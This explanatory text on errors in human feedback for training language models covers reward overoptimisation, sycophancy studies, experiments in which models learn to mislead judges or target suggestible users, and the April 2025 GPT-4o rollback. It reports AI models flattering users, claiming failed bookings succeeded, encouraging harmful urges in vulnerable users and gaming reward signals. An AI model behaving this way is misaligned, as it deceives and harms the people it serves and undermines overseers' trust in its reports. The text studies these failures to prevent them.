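For some tasks, a program can determine the model's reward by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody rates the reply, so flattery, fatigue and strategic voting can't affect the reward.

The remaining errors are in the answer key or the tests. If the tests for a bookkeeping program use only whole euros, a program that mishandles cents will pass. People also decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Liu and colleagues note that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences. A program that checks whether an AI bookkeeper's accounts add up can't determine whether the AI should call the police about a suspicious payment.

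### Testing the options

Which option works best depends on the errors in the data, so a developer should try them on its own comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons, the test could run as follows:

1. **Reserve a sample before cleaning anything.** Draw 1,000 comparisons at random and give them to people with more time, better tools or relevant expertise. For oversight questions, where no expert has the right answer, let people see examples of the consequences and hear objections before they answer. Where careful people still disagree, record the split.
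2. **Divide the sample.** Use half of it to estimate error rates and look for shared mistakes, such as a habit of choosing the longer reply. Keep the other half for testing the reward models.
3. **Train the same small model on each version of the data.** Include the untouched comparisons, a corrected set, a filtered set and a set labelled by an AI judge.
4. **Have careful judges compare the models' replies to new prompts**, without telling them which model wrote which. With 200 judgements, the margin of error on a win rate is about seven percentage points. With 1,000 it is about three.
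5. **Look separately at questions that divided the raters.** A filtered version may win overall because it serves the majority slightly better and a minority much worse.

If no version beats the untouched data by more than the margin of error, the developer can keep all the answers and spend the money on clearer questions or more time for the raters.

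## What training does with raters' mistakes

Even if a developer could remove every careless and dishonest answer, the remaining raters would still miss errors. One missed error is a small problem in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, but it becomes a large one if training teaches the model to repeat it.

### How the rating can rise while quality falls

In the earlier question about cooked rice, the model has learned four useful facts about storing it and makes up anything else it adds. The reply's actual quality rises by one point for each true claim and falls by one point for each invented one. Raters score replies the same way, except that they notice only one in four inventions. The other three look like useful detail and earn a point each. On average, an invention therefore raises the rating by 0.75 − 0.25, or half a point.

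| Claims in the reply | Average rating | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | −2 |

Training on these ratings improves the replies until they contain four claims. Beyond that, the rating keeps rising while the replies get worse, which is called overoptimisation. A developer who watched only the rating would think the replies were still improving.

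Padded replies score higher, so training makes them more common, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The raters aren't unusually bad at their job. To stop padding from raising scores, they would have to notice more than half of the inventions, which is better than people did in the summary experiment that Casper and colleagues cite. A harsher penalty would also work. If raters took off three points for each invention they noticed, the average gain from padding would be 0.75 − 0.75, or zero.

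### Measuring the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one's score as the measure of real quality.

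They applied the pressure through reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n replies to the same prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing n increases the pressure.

With both methods, the small reward model's score kept climbing, while the large one's score climbed, levelled off and then fell. Write d for the distance between the optimised replies and the original model's (the square root of a statistical measure called KL divergence). Real quality R then roughly followed

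$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the reward model's flaws take over. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning takes about 2.7 times the peak distance to do the same. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

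Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The usual penalty for diverging from the original model helped no more than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The fall in quality suggests that the score is wrong in some systematic way that training can exploit. Random error alone would not have produced it. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is real quality plus unrelated random error, and both follow a bell curve, quality still rises with the score on average, only more slowly. When quality and error vary equally, a reply that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better than the average reply.

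The experiment left out raters' mistakes because it treated the large reward model's judgments as correct by definition. It measured the gap between the raters' judgments and those of a model trained to imitate them. Training on more comparisons narrows that gap, but it also makes the reward model reproduce the raters' systematic mistakes more closely.

Methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of replies didn't help and may have made the problem worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons, which a developer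 would want when deciding whether to buy more.

### A small preference for agreement

The most studied systematic error among raters is a preference for replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

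To see whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

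In another test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time.

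Six points may sound harmless, but training can magnify a small bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from an idealised version of RLHF, in which training multiplies each reply's probability by

$$e^{\beta r}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the reply's score, and β is no longer Gao's constant but the strength of the training. Suppose 56% of raters prefer a reply that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score gap of 0.24. If the original model endorses the belief 20% of the time, the trained model will do so about 24% of the time when β is 1, 74% when β is 10 and 97% when β is 20.

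The same arithmetic reduces sycophancy when raters favor corrections. If 56% of them prefer the correction, a β of 10 cuts endorsement from 20% to about 2%. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested whether real reward models favor agreement or correction. They took questions on which a user had pushed a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others.

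This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced others.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, as happens with thumbs-up buttons. Someone who believes that rice keeps for two weeks will mistake a reply that agrees for an accurate one.

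Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five families. Models trained only to continue text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did abandon answers. When the objection named another answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training usually begins by having the model imitate example replies, before any ratings are used.

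These tests count changed answers and kind words, which isn't quite measuring flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the research doesn't examine how people perceive the replies.

### Learning to convince instead of learning to be right

A developer who suspects sycophancy can test for it by stating false beliefs and counting how often the model agrees. Errors that training has made harder to notice are a worse problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary RLHF can produce such errors.

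Researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar answers. The programming model earned its reward when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, since people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each.

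| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they hadn't become lazier. After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote, and the programs were harder to read, so the judges had to rely on those tests.

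#### Errors in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, that left too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models saw none of the story. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could only score better by sounding more convincing.

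The critics then restored the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The newer model accounts for some of the difference. When they cut the stories again, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy didn't reappear. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judging. They also found that the training program had cut about a third of the programming problems short.

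Wen and colleagues responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that people in a hurry can't check a long document either, and that many companies with less computing power than a frontier laboratory may also have to cut texts short. The first point is a fair defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding it from the model that has to answer, which no developer would do on purpose.

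The experiment is still good evidence that models learn to persuade when neither they nor their judges can work out the right answer. But when a model can work it out, giving the right answer may be the easiest way to score highly. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, models rewarded for being actually correct became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. These models were small, so the results can't be used to estimate how much the problem affects current ones.

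### Finding the users who can be influenced

The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider ratings from users a clearer case of this than ratings from paid raters. One of the critics, Carroll, had earlier studied user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Each round of training used ratings of the latest version's replies.

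In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see what the tool had done and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users described urges such as taking drugs and rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

Few real users would reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second scenario with a small minority of easily influenced users, while the rest gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to recognise them from the information it had about them. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

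Sensible feedback from most users protects the rest only if the model gives everyone the same reply. For example, if 100 users are tempted to start drinking again, 98 might approve of being talked out of it and two of being encouraged. A model that treats them all alike does best by discouraging everyone, which gets 98 approvals, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100 by encouraging the two to drink. This resembles the behavior of a model poisoned to respond to a trigger, except that no attacker is needed.

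The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on standard tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when 2% of users were affected.

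Since the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such replies. The early simulations also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers found that the model could learn to target them without this description. Paid raters are harder to target than users of a chatbot with a memory of past conversations, because the model usually has no information about the raters but has a good deal about those users.

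### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of what followed.

OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

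The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish the weights, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the flattering reply is 0.4 points behind. At 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead, so training favours it.

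The update then did well in most of OpenAI's tests. It generally scored well on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Users were also more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy to check their concern, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

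The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

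OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

### What caused it, and what OpenAI did next

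OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

The thumbs ratings added in April can't explain why the previous version was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included the March version that the company had just restored. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of its training, so the March version may have used them in some other way. The statement attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

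Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold, and by October customers could choose a friendlier personality. That month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

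Developers can also reward a model directly for avoiding sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites a document that describes such a reward and the GPT-4o rollback.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what each user wants, and rate and criticise several possible replies. Internal documents show that the contractors are training the model to be less sycophantic. They didn't write the prompts, so they have less reason than the user to enjoy being agreed with. They can still believe a persuasive falsehood, as Sharma's crowd workers sometimes did. Cox gives no figures on how much the contractors' ratings have changed the model.

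### Checks before release

A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well in a user test that counts them, whether its replies are good or merely flattering. OpenAI's user tests measured those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users' approval of HH was therefore weak evidence that it was better. A developer needs at least one measure that the training didn't reward, preferably a test with known right answers.

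A test for sycophancy could use 200 questions in which a user states a false belief. If the old version endorses the belief 20% of the time and the new one 30%, the difference exceeds the margin of error of about eight points. The developer can also track approval and correctness on the same sample. If approval rises while correctness stays flat, as in Wen's experiment, the developer should look more closely at what people are approving.

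An average can hide harm to a small group. A model that gives dangerous encouragement to 2% of users and good advice to everyone else passes 98% of a representative test. Testers have to write conversations for different kinds of users, including lonely or suggestible ones, and report the results for each group separately. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, since a general test may never include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

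Asking people later can catch mistakes that nobody could see at the time. The user who gave a thumbs-up for a non-existent flight will change their mind at the airport. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but its statement didn't explain how it would measure this. Counting how often people return won't work, because they returned more often to HH. Asking whether they still like the advice won't work either, since someone whom a chatbot has called a genius may be just as pleased a month later. It is better to ask what happened, such as whether the booking existed, the spreadsheet worked or a doctor agreed.

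These answers take weeks to arrive, and many users won't reply. Expert testers can respond before the launch, but their opinion matters only if it can stop the launch. OpenAI had such testers and overruled them. Experts can be wrong too, and Wen and colleagues warn that a persuasive model may mislead its own developers. A workable rule would be to delay the release over a serious concern until someone has turned that concern into a test and run it. For HH, the 200 questions about false beliefs might have taken a day or two.

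Monitoring after launch is a poor substitute for these checks. Users spotted HH's flattery at once because it was so crude, but by then the March version had been in use for about a month.
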